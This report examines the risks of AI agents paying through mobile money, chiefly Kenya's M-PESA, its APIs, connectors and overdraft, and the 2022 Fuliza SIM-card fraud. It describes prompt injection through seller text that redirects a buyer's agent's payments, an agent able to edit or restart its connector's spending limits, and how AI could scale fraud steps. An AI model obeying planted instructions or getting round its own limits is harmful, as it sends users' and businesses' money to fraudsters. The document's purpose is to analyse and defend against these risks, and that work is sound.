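# Risks of autonomous AI agents transacting inside mobile money economies

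## How mobile money works and what an AI agent changes

Mobile money is electronic money held in an account tied to a phone number. A mobile operator usually runs the service, and customers don't need a bank account. They give cash to a shopkeeper, who credits the same amount to their mobile money account, and they can then send it, spend it or turn it back into cash. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks for a user, and some AI agents now make payments. If people let AI agents pay from mobile money accounts, software could start payments that people now enter themselves. That could make fraud easier, help sellers keep prices high, or set off chains of automated payments that nobody intended. There is little direct evidence on AI agents using mobile money. Most of the relevant evidence comes from mobile money without AI agents or from AI agents that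 pay by other means, such as cards.

*The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) counts 347 mobile money services in 102 countries. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, publishes this count each year. The count includes only services that people without bank accounts can use and that have a network of cash agents, who are people or shops that exchange cash for mobile money and back.

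| Measure | 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 2.3 billion | +13% |
| Accounts active in a 30-day period | 593 million | +15% |
| Transactions | 125 billion | +16% |
| Value of transactions | $2.1 trillion | +23% |
| Merchant payments | $155 billion | +42% |
| Registered cash agents | 30 million | +16% |
| Cash agents active each month | 11 million | +17% |
| Cash deposited with cash agents | $430 billion | +20% |

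Two-thirds of the value of mobile money transactions moved in Sub-Saharan Africa. The average transaction was worth about $17, so a single loss is usually small, but almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had no other formal financial account in 2024. An AI agent that shops for its user would mostly make merchant payments, which account for about 7% of the total value but are the fastest-growing use. Most merchant payments happen in person, but Storchi found that the value of those made online rose by a third between September 2024 and June 2025.

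### One payment, from cash to cash

Suppose a woman in Nairobi wants to send 2,000 Kenyan shillings, about $15, to her brother in Kisumu. She uses M-PESA, a mobile money service run by the Kenyan phone company Safaricom. At a cash agent's shop she passes an identity check, hands over the notes and signs a log book. Under Safaricom's *M-PESA Customer Terms & Conditions*, her account now shows 2,000 shillings of "e-money", and a separate trustee company holds the same amount of cash for her. M-PESA is not a bank, and the balance earns no interest.

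She then opens the M-PESA menu on her phone and enters her brother's number and the amount. The phone shows the name registered to that number. Safaricom added this check because customers who mistyped a number used to learn the recipient's name only after the money had gone, according to *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers* by CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion based at the World Bank. If the name is right, she enters her PIN.

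The PIN serves as her signature. Safaricom attributes every correct PIN entry to the account's owner, whoever typed it, and treats the resulting transactions as validly authorized by that owner. The transfer goes through only if her balance covers the amount and the fee and she has not reached her daily limit. The e-money then moves at once, she and her brother each get a text message, and legal title passes to him.

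The recipient walks to a nearby cash agent, passes an identity check, starts the withdrawal on his phone inside the shop and signs another log book. He pays a fee and leaves with cash. Another person has now seen both the sender and the recipient, but only where cash changes hands. Some money never reaches the second check. In December 2025, customers worldwide withdrew 76 cents in cash for every dollar of cash they paid in, according to Storchi's figures, and a growing share leaves by bank transfer.

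### Menus, apps, APIs and payment prompts

Customers with basic phones reach their accounts through USSD, a text menu that works over the mobile network without an internet connection. Smartphone apps offer similar functions. Operators designed both for a person who reads a screen and types a PIN.

Businesses connect through an API, an interface through which one program sends instructions to another. Its most familiar product is the payment prompt, a request on the customer's phone that moves money only after the customer approves it. MTN's *Use Cases*, a guide for programmers from one of Africa's largest mobile operators, describes the sequence. An online shop's program sends MTN the amount and the customer's phone number. MTN marks the request as pending, and the customer reviews it and then approves or rejects it through the USSD menu or the app. MTN then reports the outcome to the shop's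 program. M-PESA's version is called STK Push, and the customer approves it by entering a PIN, according to Mong'are's *M-Pesa Express (STK Push) API Guide*.

A payment prompt covers a single payment. For repeated payments, MTN offers a pre-approval, where the customer agrees once and the business can then debit the account without asking again. MTN also offers a broader consent that lets a business send transfers, pay merchants or pay into bank accounts on the customer's behalf, to any recipient, until the customer revokes it or any agreed period ends. Both are mandates, meaning that the user gives advance permission for someone or something else to pay from the account within stated limits.

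Those limits can be loose. GSMA's *Mobile Money API Specification 1.2.0* (2021), a non-binding template for operators, defines a mandate as a set of data fields. Of the fields that restrict payments, only the start date is required. The end date, frequency, number of payments and maximum amount are optional, and without a maximum, the payee can take any amount. A maximum applies to each payment request, not the running total, so a water company with a mandate for up to 500 shillings and no other limit could collect 500 shillings repeatedly without breaching the mandate. Operators can add their own limits, such as the daily ceiling on an M-PESA account.

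The template also ties each mandate to one payee, which suits a water bill. A shopping AI agent would need to pay sellers the user has never heard of, which calls for consent closer to MTN's broader form.

### Why a completed transfer is hard to recover

Safaricom treats a completed M-PESA transaction as "final and irrevocable", but it may reverse one at its own discretion if the sender shows good grounds, such as fraud or an obvious error. The sender must claim within a month, and the recipient must not yet have redeemed the money. Once the recipient has cashed or spent it, Safaricom accepts no duty to refund the sender, even if the sender paid under duress.

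A reversal can also depend on the recipient's consent. M-PESA holds the disputed sum while the recipient gets an automated call to approve or decline the reversal, according to Switch TV, a Kenyan broadcaster. If the recipient declines, the sender may have to approach that person directly or go to the police, according to a June 2026 Safaricom reply to customers covered in People Daily's *Safaricom explains steps to take when wrong-money recipient declines MPESA reversal requests* (2026). This procedure works tolerably when the money went by accident to an honest stranger, but a thief will decline or, more likely, will have emptied the account before the call comes.

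Recovering money sent to the wrong person usually depends on speed. CGAP found that before the name check existed, the unintended recipient had usually withdrawn the money or passed it on by the time the sender reached customer service. An older case study by IFC, the World Bank Group's arm for private investment, found that about 4.3% of M-PESA users had sent money to the wrong person, and only a third of those had got it back. The study predates today's reversal process, so it is a poor guide to current recovery rates. It does show how hard it is to recover an instant transfer through a slow complaint, even though most of those recipients had not set out to steal.

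### What makes software an AI agent

Payment companies have used AI since the 1980s, mainly to judge payments that people had started. A fraud-scoring model turns the details of a transaction into a risk score, and the same details always produce the same score. A chatbot writes an answer and leaves any action to the reader. In *The Next Wave Arrives*, a study from the US non-profit FinRegLab, Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) distinguish AI agents from both by what they do after a user sets a goal. An agent breaks the goal into steps, gathers new information, uses tools such as web search or another company's API, and continues without needing a new instruction for each step. Some agents can also operate the screens of ordinary apps. Agents vary considerably in how independently they work, and Quick and colleagues caution that firms sometimes apply the label to advice chatbots that cannot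 act.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Davidovic and Tourpe (April 2026), gives the example of an AI agent that tracks the level in a household gas tank, finds the cheapest supplier and orders a refill. The note describes this as a change from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". The agent's decisions come from a language model, which produces text by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can lead to different choices on different days, and some of those choices may rest on facts the model has made up.

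The commercial trials that Davidovic and Tourpe describe involve card networks, online retailers, technology companies and PayPal, but no mobile money operators. Operators have, however, been connecting their accounts to card payment systems. Storchi lists a virtual Mastercard for MTN's customers in Uganda, a similar card from Airtel Africa, and a link between GCash, a Philippine mobile money service, and Google Pay. An AI agent built to pay by card could in principle spend a mobile money balance through such a link, even if the operator had built nothing for AI agents.

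AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which USSD menus are not. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. A dishonest seller could hide an instruction in a product description for any AI agent that reads it to pay a deposit to a certain phone number, and the buyer might never see it.

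### Where the AI agent enters the payment

Davidovic and Tourpe divide a payment into three layers. In the intent layer, someone or something decides what to pay for, whom to pay and how much. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules determine whether the payment may go ahead. In the settlement layer, the payment rail (the system that carries the instruction and moves the money) executes the payment without reinterpreting it. The model is an account of how they think payment systems should work, not a description of every existing one. They would confine AI agents' unpredictable reasoning to the intent layer and keep the other two strictly rule-bound, because the main danger they see is an adaptive system making irreversible payments without proper controls.

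The transfer from Nairobi to Kisumu fits this scheme. An AI agent could enter it in two ways, and each would affect the PIN differently.

| Layer | A person pays alone | An AI agent triggers a payment prompt | An AI agent pays under a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The customer picks the recipient and amount | The AI agent picks them | The AI agent picks them |
| Authorisation | The customer enters a PIN; the operator checks balance and limits | The customer reads the prompt and enters a PIN; the operator checks balance and limits | The operator checks the mandate, balance and limits; no PIN |
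| Settlement | The operator moves the e-money | The operator moves the e-money | The operator moves the e-money |

With a payment prompt, a person must still approve the payment before the money moves. The protection this gives depends on what the person can see. The prompt shows the payment but not the web pages the AI agent read before choosing the seller. A customer who has approved many sensible purchases may well approve the next one without much thought.

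Under a mandate, nobody reviews individual payments. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that under most payment law, each payment order should trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised representative, and a broad mandate weakens that link. They emphasise mandates that are digitally signed and specify who may act, for what purpose and up to what amount. Such a mandate can stop an AI agent from exceeding its limits, but it cannot ensure that the user would have wanted every payment within them. If a planted instruction has changed the agent's choice of recipient, and the mandate permits that recipient and amount, the authorisation layer will approve the payment and the settlement layer will make it final.

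The user could also simply give the AI agent their PIN. Safaricom forbids customers to disclose it to any third party and accepts no liability for losses that result. Because the company attributes each correct PIN entry to the customer, its records would show the AI agent's payments as the customer's own.

### Fraud, collusion and runaway interaction

Criminals might use AI agents to run more scams at once, with messages tailored to each target. They might also deceive a victim's own agent, through prompt injection or just a convincing fake shop. Deceiving the agent resembles authorised payment fraud, in which the account holder is tricked into approving a payment, except that the account holder may have approved only a mandate some weeks earlier. Familiar mobile money scams already work mostly by deceiving or impersonating people, so neither method would require breaking the payment system.

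Collusion is harder to see in payment records. It occurs when parties who should act independently, such as competing sellers, coordinate at someone else's expense. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, and pricing software might do this without anyone planning it. Every payment can be properly authorised and correctly settled, and buyers who have received their goods have no transaction to dispute because the harm is in the price. Identity checks and limits on payment amounts do little to prevent this, and a regulator would have to compare prices across many sellers to detect it.

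A runaway interaction, in which automated actions trigger one another faster than people can stop them, requires no bad intent. In a hypothetical case, a shop's AI agent debits a customer under a pre-approval, but the message confirming the payment never arrives. MTN sends that message only once and expects the shop's program to query the status if nothing arrives. A badly designed program might instead assume that the debit failed and try again. The customer's own AI agent, set to keep the balance above some minimum, tops up the account from a bank, which lets the next debit succeed. The pre-approval's maximum per payment would not end the loop, because each debit stays below it, but a cap on the total or on the number of payments per day would.

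Davidovic and Tourpe distinguish two related dangers. The first is speed itself, which can overload payment systems and spread an error before anyone notices it. The second is correlated behaviour, in which many AI agents built on similar models pay at the same moment or choose the same route. These agents need not react to one another, as a thousand of them could all decide to pay rent at one minute past midnight. The effect on the payment rail may look the same as that of a loop, in which two programs keep triggering each other, but spreading payments out over time helps only with the correlated payments.

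### UPI as a comparison

UPI, India's Unified Payments Interface, is a mobile system for instant payments, mainly between bank accounts. Most of it falls outside the GSMA's definition of mobile money, which excludes services that use the phone only as another way into a conventional bank account. M-PESA's operator issues the e-money and records who owns it, whereas UPI carries instructions between the banks that hold the money, and a customer can use it for years without meeting a cash agent. Paying is much the same on both, however, since people use a phone and a PIN to send mostly small sums, and the transfer takes seconds. Storchi cites a press count of more than 20 billion UPI payments in August 2025, roughly twice what all the world's mobile money services handled in an average month that year. Events in India also bear directly on AI agents in mobile money, including a national payment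 outage in 2025 and a plan to let AI agents pay through UPI.

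## Kenya's M-PESA: the ways an AI agent can already pay

An AI agent can already start payments on M-PESA, though mostly for businesses. Safaricom gives businesses an API, and independent programmers have written connectors that let AI models use it. Ordinary customers have fewer options. Safaricom's own AI feature fills in a payment form for the customer to approve. Two other services, for standing orders and shared wallets, let money leave an account without its owner approving each payment, but Safaricom designed both for human users. In April 2026, a Safaricom manager described a future app that would pay on its own.

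| Tool | Status | Who approves a payment |
|---|---|---|
| M-Ratiba (standing orders) | Live since October 2024 | The account holder, once, at set-up |
| Daraja (API for businesses) | Live; version 3.0 dates from November 2025 | The paying customer or the business, depending on the call |
| Shiriki Pay (shared wallets) | On trial from January 2026, launched in November 2026 | The person the account holder has named |
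| AI Pay (reads receipts) | Live since October 2026 | The account holder, every time |
| mpesa-mcp and similar connectors | Unofficial | Depends on the call and the settings |
| "Agentic" version of Safaricom's app | Discussed in April 2026, no known launch | Undecided |

### Daraja and the direction of the money

Businesses connect to M-PESA through an API called Daraja. When Safaricom upgraded it to version 3.0, a quarter of all M-PESA transactions already ran through APIs, according to *Safaricom unveils Daraja 3.0 as M-PESA API transactions surge* (Kanali, 2025). The platform had more than 105,000 outside developers and 66,000 integrations, up from about 90,000 and 40,000 a year earlier (Safaricom, 2024). These figures cover banks, fintech companies and retailers, and much of their software follows fixed rules, so they show how common automated payments are, not how common AI agents are.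 Version 3.0 also added APIs that let internet-connected devices start payments by themselves, such as a water pump that pays for power when its credit runs low. An AI agent could presumably use the same APIs.

API Evangelist's *M-Pesa (Safaricom Daraja)* describes some Daraja calls that collect money and others that send it. To collect money, a business can send a customer a payment prompt, and the customer enters a PIN to pay. To pay a refund or a salary, the business's software presents its Daraja credentials, and the money leaves the business's account without anyone having to enter a PIN on a phone.

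An AI agent that holds those credentials can therefore pay people at any hour without anyone's help. It can't take money from a customer's personal balance this way, because payouts draw on the business's account. Someone who manipulated the agent would be stealing from the shop, charity or employer that runs it.

Daraja also reports results in a way that could mislead an AI agent. It first acknowledges a request, then sends the outcome in a separate message up to a minute later, so an AI agent that sees only the acknowledgement may take it for a completed payment. parseen254's *daraja-mcp*, the documentation of one of the unofficial connectors, warns that Safaricom doesn't sign the outcome messages. If a shop's system accepts messages from any address, a fraudster could send a false one to mark an unpaid order as paid, and an AI agent handling deliveries might release the goods. A shop can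 block this by accepting messages only from Safaricom's published addresses.

### mpesa-mcp, an unofficial connector

Gabriel Mahia's mpesa-mcp is a free program that lets an AI model call Daraja. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools. A shopkeeper who has installed it might ask an AI model to collect 500 shillings for an order. The model picks the tool for payment prompts and fills in the customer's number, the amount and the order reference. The program passes these to Daraja, and the prompt appears on the customer's phone. About ten to thirty seconds later, the model can check whether the customer paid, cancelled or didn't respond.

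Here the PIN gives the customer a chance to catch the AI agent's mistakes. The documentation on Glama's *mpesa-mcp* page may contain such a mistake. Under a heading about paying field workers, it suggests telling the AI agent to send a 300-shilling payment prompt to each of twelve workers. But a payment prompt collects money from the person who receives it, so each worker would get a request to pay 300 shillings. Most would presumably decline. If the AI agent had instead sent money out when it should have collected it, no customer would have had to approve the payment.

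Eight other tools send money out, including to a person, a shop or the tax authority. The documentation warns that "a language model can be talked into paying anyone any amount". Mahia has added several limits that apply to these tools when the program handles real money.

| Limit on payouts | Default | What the business running the program can change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | 20,000 shillings | Set another amount or remove the cap |
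| Total per session | 50,000 shillings | Set another amount or remove the cap; a restart also resets the count |
| Permitted recipients | Anyone | Restrict payments to a list of phone numbers and businesses |
| Human approval | Required for each payment | Let the model confirm, or remove the requirement |

The program asks a person to approve the exact recipient and amount through the app running the AI model. The approval works once and expires after five minutes, and a changed amount needs a new one. The program also has an older check, a confirmation that the model supplies itself, but a model tricked into paying would supply that too. Some AI apps can't show the approval request, and with those the program refuses to pay unless the business has set it to accept the model's own confirmation.

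The session total guards against an AI agent repeating a payout because it got no reply. The program adds each payment to the total when authorising it, and doesn't subtract the amount if the call then seems to fail, because a call that timed out may still have moved money. If an AI agent kept repeating a 20,000-shilling payment, the program would allow two attempts and refuse the third.

mpesa-mcp, not Safaricom, enforces all of these limits, and it runs on a computer that the business controls or rents. The AI model can't change the limits through the payment tools, but an AI agent that can also run commands on that computer might be able to restart the program or edit its settings. The documentation therefore advises businesses to connect an account that holds only what they are prepared to lose, and to use any approval controls that M-PESA offers on business accounts. Limiting the account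 balance is probably the most dependable protection, because it caps the loss even if every setting in the program fails, provided nobody keeps topping up the account.

Some of the limits are also recent. An earlier release, documented on PyPI's *mpesa-mcp* page, had no stated spending caps or recipient list and left confirmation to the AI app. However, it could send value out only by buying phone credit. Until version 0.5.0, the default caps were 100,000 shillings per payment and 300,000 per session. Anyone who hasn't updated the program still has the older settings.

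Few people seem to use *mpesa-mcp*. Its Socket page recorded 29 downloads in a week for version 0.2.4, which came before the caps. One rival, the daraja-mcp connector, covers 26 Daraja products, including payouts, and carries a notice that Safaricom has not endorsed it. It also gives the AI model some fraud checks, such as looking up when a phone number last moved to a new SIM card. That could expose a SIM swap, where a fraudster moves a victim's number to their own SIM card. A business could also write a private connector, which would not appear in download counts.

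### AI Pay and M-Ratiba

AI Pay is Safaricom's own AI payment feature. A customer scans a printed or handwritten receipt in My OneApp, the company's main app, and the software fills in the amount and the number of the business to pay. The customer then confirms with a PIN or fingerprint (Ngugi, 2026, *Safaricom AI Pay Lets M-PESA Users Scan Receipts to Pay*). Because the customer decides what to buy and whether to pay, AI Pay falls well short of an AI agent.

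AI Pay's main weakness is that it relies on whatever is written on the receipt. Bwire (2026) notes in *Safaricom's New M-PESA Scan-to-Pay, Tap-to-Pay and AI Pay* that AI Pay reads the text of a receipt, whereas Safaricom's separate Scan-to-Pay feature reads a QR code linked to the merchant's payment number. A fraudster could print a receipt with their own number on it. AI Pay doesn't create this risk, since a customer who typed in the number would lose the same money, but people may check details less carefully when software has filled them in. AI Pay should also prevent some typing errors but introduce others when it reads untidy handwriting.

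M-Ratiba, a standing-order service, goes further because it doesn't require a PIN for each payment. More than a million customers opted in during its first month. The customer chooses the recipient, amount, frequency and first and last dates, then enters a PIN. After that, the payments go out automatically, according to Safaricom's customer FAQ, *M-PESA Ratiba*. Customers who set up an order through the text menu get no reminder before the money leaves.

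An M-Ratiba order is a mandate, but a much narrower one than the GSMA's template allows, because the customer has to fix both dates and the exact sum. Nobody can edit an order once it exists, so an AI agent could not use it to pay a different seller or a higher price. This makes M-Ratiba fairly safe for rent but nearly useless for shopping. A failed payment does not trigger repeated attempts. If the balance is too low, the transaction fails, and the customer has to pay manually once the scheduled time has passed.

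The total can still become large. Safaricom doesn't limit how many standing orders a customer creates, and the ordinary M-PESA limits of 250,000 shillings per transaction and 500,000 per day apply. An order for 52 payments of 2,000 shillings would commit a customer to 104,000 shillings with one PIN entry. Both mpesa-mcp and daraja-mcp let an AI agent propose such an order, and a customer who looked only at the first payment could approve far more than they intended. For now, a business must sign a commercial agreement with Safaricom before it can create these orders through Daraja, so an AI agent can't simply start offering them.

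### Shiriki Pay and the 100,000-shilling limit

Shiriki Pay lets an M-PESA customer, the sponsor, name other people who may spend from the sponsor's account. TechCabal's *We tested M-PESA’s latest feature Shiriki Pay. Here’s how it works* (2026) described a trial that began in January with two beneficiaries per sponsor. By the official launch on 24 November, Safaricom allowed five and reported 3.7 million opt-ins. Wakoba (2026) calculated in *Safaricom’s Shiriki Pay Attracts 3.7 Million Users* that this was about 9% of M-PESA's 41 million customers. Safaricom did not disclose how many of those who opted in use the feature to pay.

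To set up Shiriki Pay, the sponsor enters the beneficiary's M-PESA number, sets a monthly limit of up to 20,000 shillings and confirms with a PIN. According to Money254's *Shiriki Pay* guide, the beneficiary then pays by selecting the shared wallet, entering the recipient and amount, and confirming with their own PIN. The sponsor doesn't approve the payment. In an interview in Hivisasa Africa's *Safaricom Chief Explains How Shiriki Pay Works As Service Surpasses 3.7m Customers* (2026), Safaricom executive Stephen Chege presented this as the point of the service, since the beneficiary doesn't have to wait at a till for the sponsor to answer the phone. The sponsor can see each transaction afterwards, change the limit or end the arrangement.

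Five beneficiaries, each with the highest limit of 20,000 shillings a month, could together spend 100,000 shillings a month, or about $770. *More than 3.7 million Kenyans opt into Shiriki Pay* (Williams, 2026) gives the same total from Safaricom's published answers to customers. The money comes out of the sponsor's ordinary balance, so the actual loss also depends on that balance. Beneficiaries can also spend borrowed money if the sponsor has switched on Fuliza, M-PESA's overdraft, for shared payments.

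One person can be a beneficiary of three sponsors at once, so whoever controls that person's phone and PIN could spend up to 60,000 shillings a month from three other people's accounts. Beneficiaries can't withdraw cash from a sponsor's account, but they can send money to other people, who can withdraw it. If the monthly limit resets on the first of the month, five beneficiaries could spend 200,000 shillings within two days, half before the reset and half after.

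If an AI agent operates a beneficiary's phone and has the PIN, the sponsor's limit still holds, but no person approves the payments. The sponsor agreed to trust a relative or an employee and may not know that software is doing the spending. An AI agent following a planted instruction could use up 20,000 shillings in minutes, while a person buying groceries might take weeks. The sponsor can revoke access, but only after noticing the problem. According to Money254, sponsors can choose a daily limit instead of a monthly one, which would slow such losses.

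Responsibility would also be harder to assign. Safaricom holds customers responsible for their own PINs, but here the PIN belongs to the beneficiary and the money to the sponsor. It is unclear from public descriptions of Shiriki Pay which of them would bear the loss.

People have already abused the service without AI. In July 2026 Safaricom warned that fraudsters were starting friendly conversations with customers and then asking to become beneficiaries (Kamau, 2026, *How Fraudsters Are Exploiting M-PESA's Shiriki Pay Feature*). The sponsor enters a real PIN, and the fraudster then spends within a limit the sponsor has set. An AI agent that could hold many such conversations at once would suit this scam well, although Kamau does not mention fraudsters using AI.

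Shiriki Pay could also make an AI agent safer. A customer determined to have an agent do their shopping could put it on a second phone number, name that number as a beneficiary and set a limit of, say, 2,000 shillings. The agent could not see the main balance, and Safaricom would enforce the limit on its own systems, where software on the phone could not change it. This would protect the customer better than giving the agent the PIN to the main account. But giving the second number's PIN to a third party's software would still break the rule against sharing PINs, and the published controls don't let the customer restrict spending to particular shops.

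### Safaricom's plans for an app that pays by itself

Safaricom presented My OneApp at Decode 4.0, its developer conference in Nairobi in April 2026. Peter Gichangi, who leads the company's work on such apps, described a future version that would pay the rent on the first of the month, choose the taxi company with the better deal that day, and order breakfast where the user would earn the most loyalty points. According to Khusoko, a news site, he treated this as the company's roadmap, but said of AI agents trading with one another that "we are not there yet".

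The rent payment needs little new technology, since M-Ratiba can already send a fixed sum to a landlord. The taxi and the breakfast are harder because the app would choose the seller, partly from offers that sellers and their AI agents supply. Sellers would then have a reason to write offers that appeal to the software, and a dishonest seller could try prompt injection.

Other speakers at the conference wanted tighter permissions. Henry Thuku of Visa argued that an AI agent should be able to make only the specific kinds of payment its user has authorised. Stella Muraguri, a Kenyan lawyer, objected to an instruction as loose as "pay all my electricity bill". She thought the user's consent should state how much the app may pay and to which account, so that the user isn't responsible when it pays a random number. A permission that strict would closely resemble M-Ratiba and would rule out much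 of what Gichangi described.

Muraguri also warned that fraud grows with automation. TechTrends' *How Safaricom Is Building for Automated Commerce* reports a related concern from the same discussion, that software that can split and move funds at scale could help criminals launder money. Ordinary M-PESA limits apply to each account, so such a scheme would need many accounts or a business's payout credentials. The speakers offered no evidence that this had happened, and their warnings concerned a product that Safaricom had not built. AI Pay, which arrived six months later, still requires the customer's final approval.

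### Other operators and the record of losses

There is no known live feature that lets a customer's AI agent pay through Airtel Money, MTN's MoMo, GCash or bKash, the large Bangladeshi service, though small trials may have gone unreported. PayLink, another unofficial connector, lets AI agents send M-PESA payment prompts and lists Airtel Money as "coming soon", according to ecommerceguide's *PayLink* entry. Operators don't have to launch such a feature for AI agents to use their services. A programmer could use MTN's existing API to build a connector for MoMo, much as Mahia did for M-PESA.

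No one appears to have documented a case of a user's AI agent losing money from a mobile money account, either. This is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone appears to use the connectors and Safaricom's customer features still rely on people to set up or confirm payments. A loss might also be hard to recognise as an agent's, because M-PESA's records would attribute it to the owner of the PIN or to the business whose credentials the software used. The victim might report it as ordinary fraud or a mistake.

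## The Fuliza overdraft fraud and the common mobile money scams

Kenyan prosecutors accuse eight men of taking about 450 million shillings ($3.5 million) in 2022 through Fuliza, M-PESA's overdraft. The men allegedly borrowed on fraudulently registered SIM cards, then threw them away. Neither the police statement nor the High Court judgment mentions AI. But much of the work was repeating simple steps on thousands of accounts, which an AI agent could do for little money. The rest needed identity details, physical SIM cards and people who could collect cash. Most everyday M-PESA scams need far fewer accounts, because they work by persuading one person at a time.

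### How Fuliza works

Fuliza covers the shortfall when a customer pays more than their M-PESA balance. Someone who has 300 shillings and sends 1,000 borrows the other 700. Two Kenyan banks, NCBA and KCB, lend the money. The service had 9.1 million users, according to *Sh629 billion borrowed through fuliza as users hit 9.1 million* (Achieng, 2025).

Under Safaricom's *TERMS AND CONDITIONS FOR THE FULIZA M-PESA SERVICE*, borrowers must be at least 18 and have used M-PESA actively for the previous six months. They may sign up with more than one phone number, and Safaricom may check their details against the government's population register. A credit score sets each customer's limit, based on their use of Safaricom's services and their repayment of earlier loans. In NCBA's *FULIZA KEY FACTS DOCUMENT V2* (2019), limits ran from 500 to 100,000 shillings and the bank reviewed them every 90 days.

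Fuliza borrowers pay a one-off access fee of 1%, a daily fee until they repay, and 20% excise duty on both fees. Including duty, the daily fee is 6 shillings on a debt of 501 to 1,000 shillings and at most 30 shillings on the largest debts. Debts of up to 100 shillings have no daily fee. HapaKenya (2022) reported that small loans had no daily fee for the first three days. If that still holds, borrowing 1,000 shillings for ten days costs 54 shillings, and if not, it costs 72.

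The customer has 30 days to repay. Safaricom collects the debt automatically from any money that reaches the account. This works well when borrowers keep using their number but recovers nothing if they abandon it.

Fuliza also weakens one of the simplest protections against a faulty AI agent, which is to keep little money in the account. Suppose a user has 500 shillings and an unused overdraft of 5,000, and gives an AI agent the PIN. Bad payments could then cost the user 5,500 shillings plus fees, and Safaricom would take the debt out of the next wages paid into the account. A customer who puts an AI agent on a separate number can avoid this by leaving Fuliza off on that number.

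### The SIM card fraud

ScamWatchHQ, a website that tracks scams, describes a scheme that used 123,000 fraudulently registered SIM cards to take 500 million shillings. Police and court records support the general story but not both numbers.

The larger number comes from a police statement reposted as KICTANet's *FULIZA LOSES CLOSE TO SH 500 MILLION TO SCAMMERS*. Detectives counted over 123,000 new phone numbers that joined Fuliza and borrowed in January 2022 alone, then went dead. The Star (2023) carried the same account in February 2023. *Eight Charged with Stealing Sh449 Million from NCBA Bank Through Fuliza* (Wanjohi, 2023) reports that days later, prosecutors told a Nairobi court the 123,000 had joined between January and July.

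According to a later civil judgment, the High Court of Kenya's *Asset Recovery Agency v Rono & 6 others* (2024), the state's investigator swore that the network had registered over 19,000 SIM cards. The Eastleigh Voice, however, reported that the same agency put the figure at 123,000. Perhaps 123,000 is the number of all suspicious borrowers and 19,000 the number investigators could tie to this group, but neither the police nor the court has explained the gap.

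The amount is clearer. The charge sheet alleges that the men stole 449,647,200 shillings from NCBA between 1 January and 4 July 2022, which the police rounded up to "close to" 500 million. That averages about 3,700 shillings per phone number if there were 123,000 numbers, or 23,700 if there were 19,000. Both averages fall within Fuliza's limits, so either count could be right.

The scheme started with SIM cards registered under invented or stolen identities. Police suspected that one man had access to the National Registration Bureau's database, invented ID numbers, used them to register SIM cards and sold the cards to the others. But the High Court heard that the network used real people's ID details without their knowledge. A check against the population register should reject an invented number but would accept a stolen one. Up to five lines shared one identity card. Police searched the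 suspects' homes and found more than 1,000 registration forms and 14 phones of the kind used to register SIM cards.

The group then built up credit on each phone number by borrowing small sums and repaying them. When a number reached its credit limit, they borrowed one last time and disposed of the SIM card. If Safaricom applied its six-month rule, numbers that borrowed in January 2022 had been active since at least July 2021. Bank records show that one suspect's account began receiving unexplained mobile money in February 2021, which fits a long preparation.

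The group then had to turn the borrowed money into cash. NCBA tells customers that they cannot withdraw Fuliza money, although Achieng lists withdrawals among its uses. The group sent the loans to a second set of phone numbers and then to bank accounts, or withdrew the cash and deposited it again. Police found that some lines were registered as cash agents, so transfers from them could pass as float, the e-money an agent keeps for serving customers. On some days one bank account received more than 90 deposits, from SIM cards that the group replaced every two or three days.

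Investigators traced 3.1 billion shillings into that account and 1.7 billion into another, several times the sum in the criminal charge. Some of this may be the same money passing through more than once, or money from before 2022. The judge did not reconcile the totals, so the charge sheet's figure is the better estimate of NCBA's loss.

Fuliza's managers reported the unusual borrowing in August 2022, seven months after the January surge. Police arrested the eight men in February 2023, and they denied all 13 counts. The trial was still moving slowly in July 2025, when a magistrate postponed a hearing because the defence lawyer was absent and the prosecution had no witnesses in court (Bogeta, 2025, *Hearing of Sh500m Fuliza fraud case set for July 17*). There is no known verdict. In the separate civil case, the High Court ordered seven respondents in October 2024 to forfeit six vehicles and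 five motorcycles as proceeds of crime. That case required proof only on the balance of probabilities, and only two of the seven filed a defence.

### What an AI agent would change

| Stage | Work an AI agent could take over | What the fraudsters would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining identities | Sorting stolen ID details | The stolen details, or an insider who can reach them |
| Registering SIM cards | Filling in forms and matching identities to numbers | SIM cards and a registration phone |
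| Building credit | Making small payments and repayments on every number | Working SIM cards and six months |
| Taking the last loan | Borrowing up to the limit on many numbers at once | Phones or modems that hold the cards |
| Moving the money | Splitting sums and picking routes | Receiving accounts in somebody's name |
| Collecting cash | Planning who withdraws what, and where | People to visit cash agents or cash machines |

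An AI agent would save the most labour in building credit. Suppose borrowing and repaying takes five minutes per phone number. One round on 19,000 numbers would take about 1,600 hours, or 25 days for eight people working eight hours a day. The same team would need 160 days for 123,000 numbers. Software could handle many numbers at once and work through the night.

An ordinary script could do much of this too, because Fuliza's menus are short and predictable. An AI agent would handle unexpected messages better, and it could vary amounts and timing so that thousands of accounts looked less alike. Its advantage over a script is probably smaller than a script's advantage over typing by hand.

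Hardware would limit both. Police recovered about 40 phones, so even with 19,000 cards, each phone would have been used for nearly 500 of them. Somebody had to swap the cards by hand, unless the group also had equipment that holds many cards at a time.

Speed would help the group most at the end of the fraud, when it takes its last loans. An unpaid loan only becomes a default after 30 days, so a group that took all its last loans in one night could disappear before anyone noticed missed repayments. However, the surge in borrowing would be visible immediately, and the group would still have to move the money out. M-PESA currently limits each account to 500,000 shillings per day, so moving 450 million in one day would take at least 900 accounts. Recruiting account holders or registering new accounts, and sending people to collect the cash, would take about as long with an AI agent as without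 one.

### The common scams and the controls that fail

| Scam | How it works | Control that fails |
|---|---|---|
| SIM swap | The fraudster takes over the victim's number and receives their calls and codes | The identity check before the operator replaces a card |
| Impersonation of staff | Someone posing as an employee asks for a PIN or a payment | The PIN, which cannot show who typed it or why |
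| False "sent by mistake" message | The victim "returns" money that never arrived | The text message as proof of payment |
| Fraud against cash agents | A customer fakes a wrong transfer and talks the cash agent through a "correction" | The official reversal process, which the cash agent bypasses |
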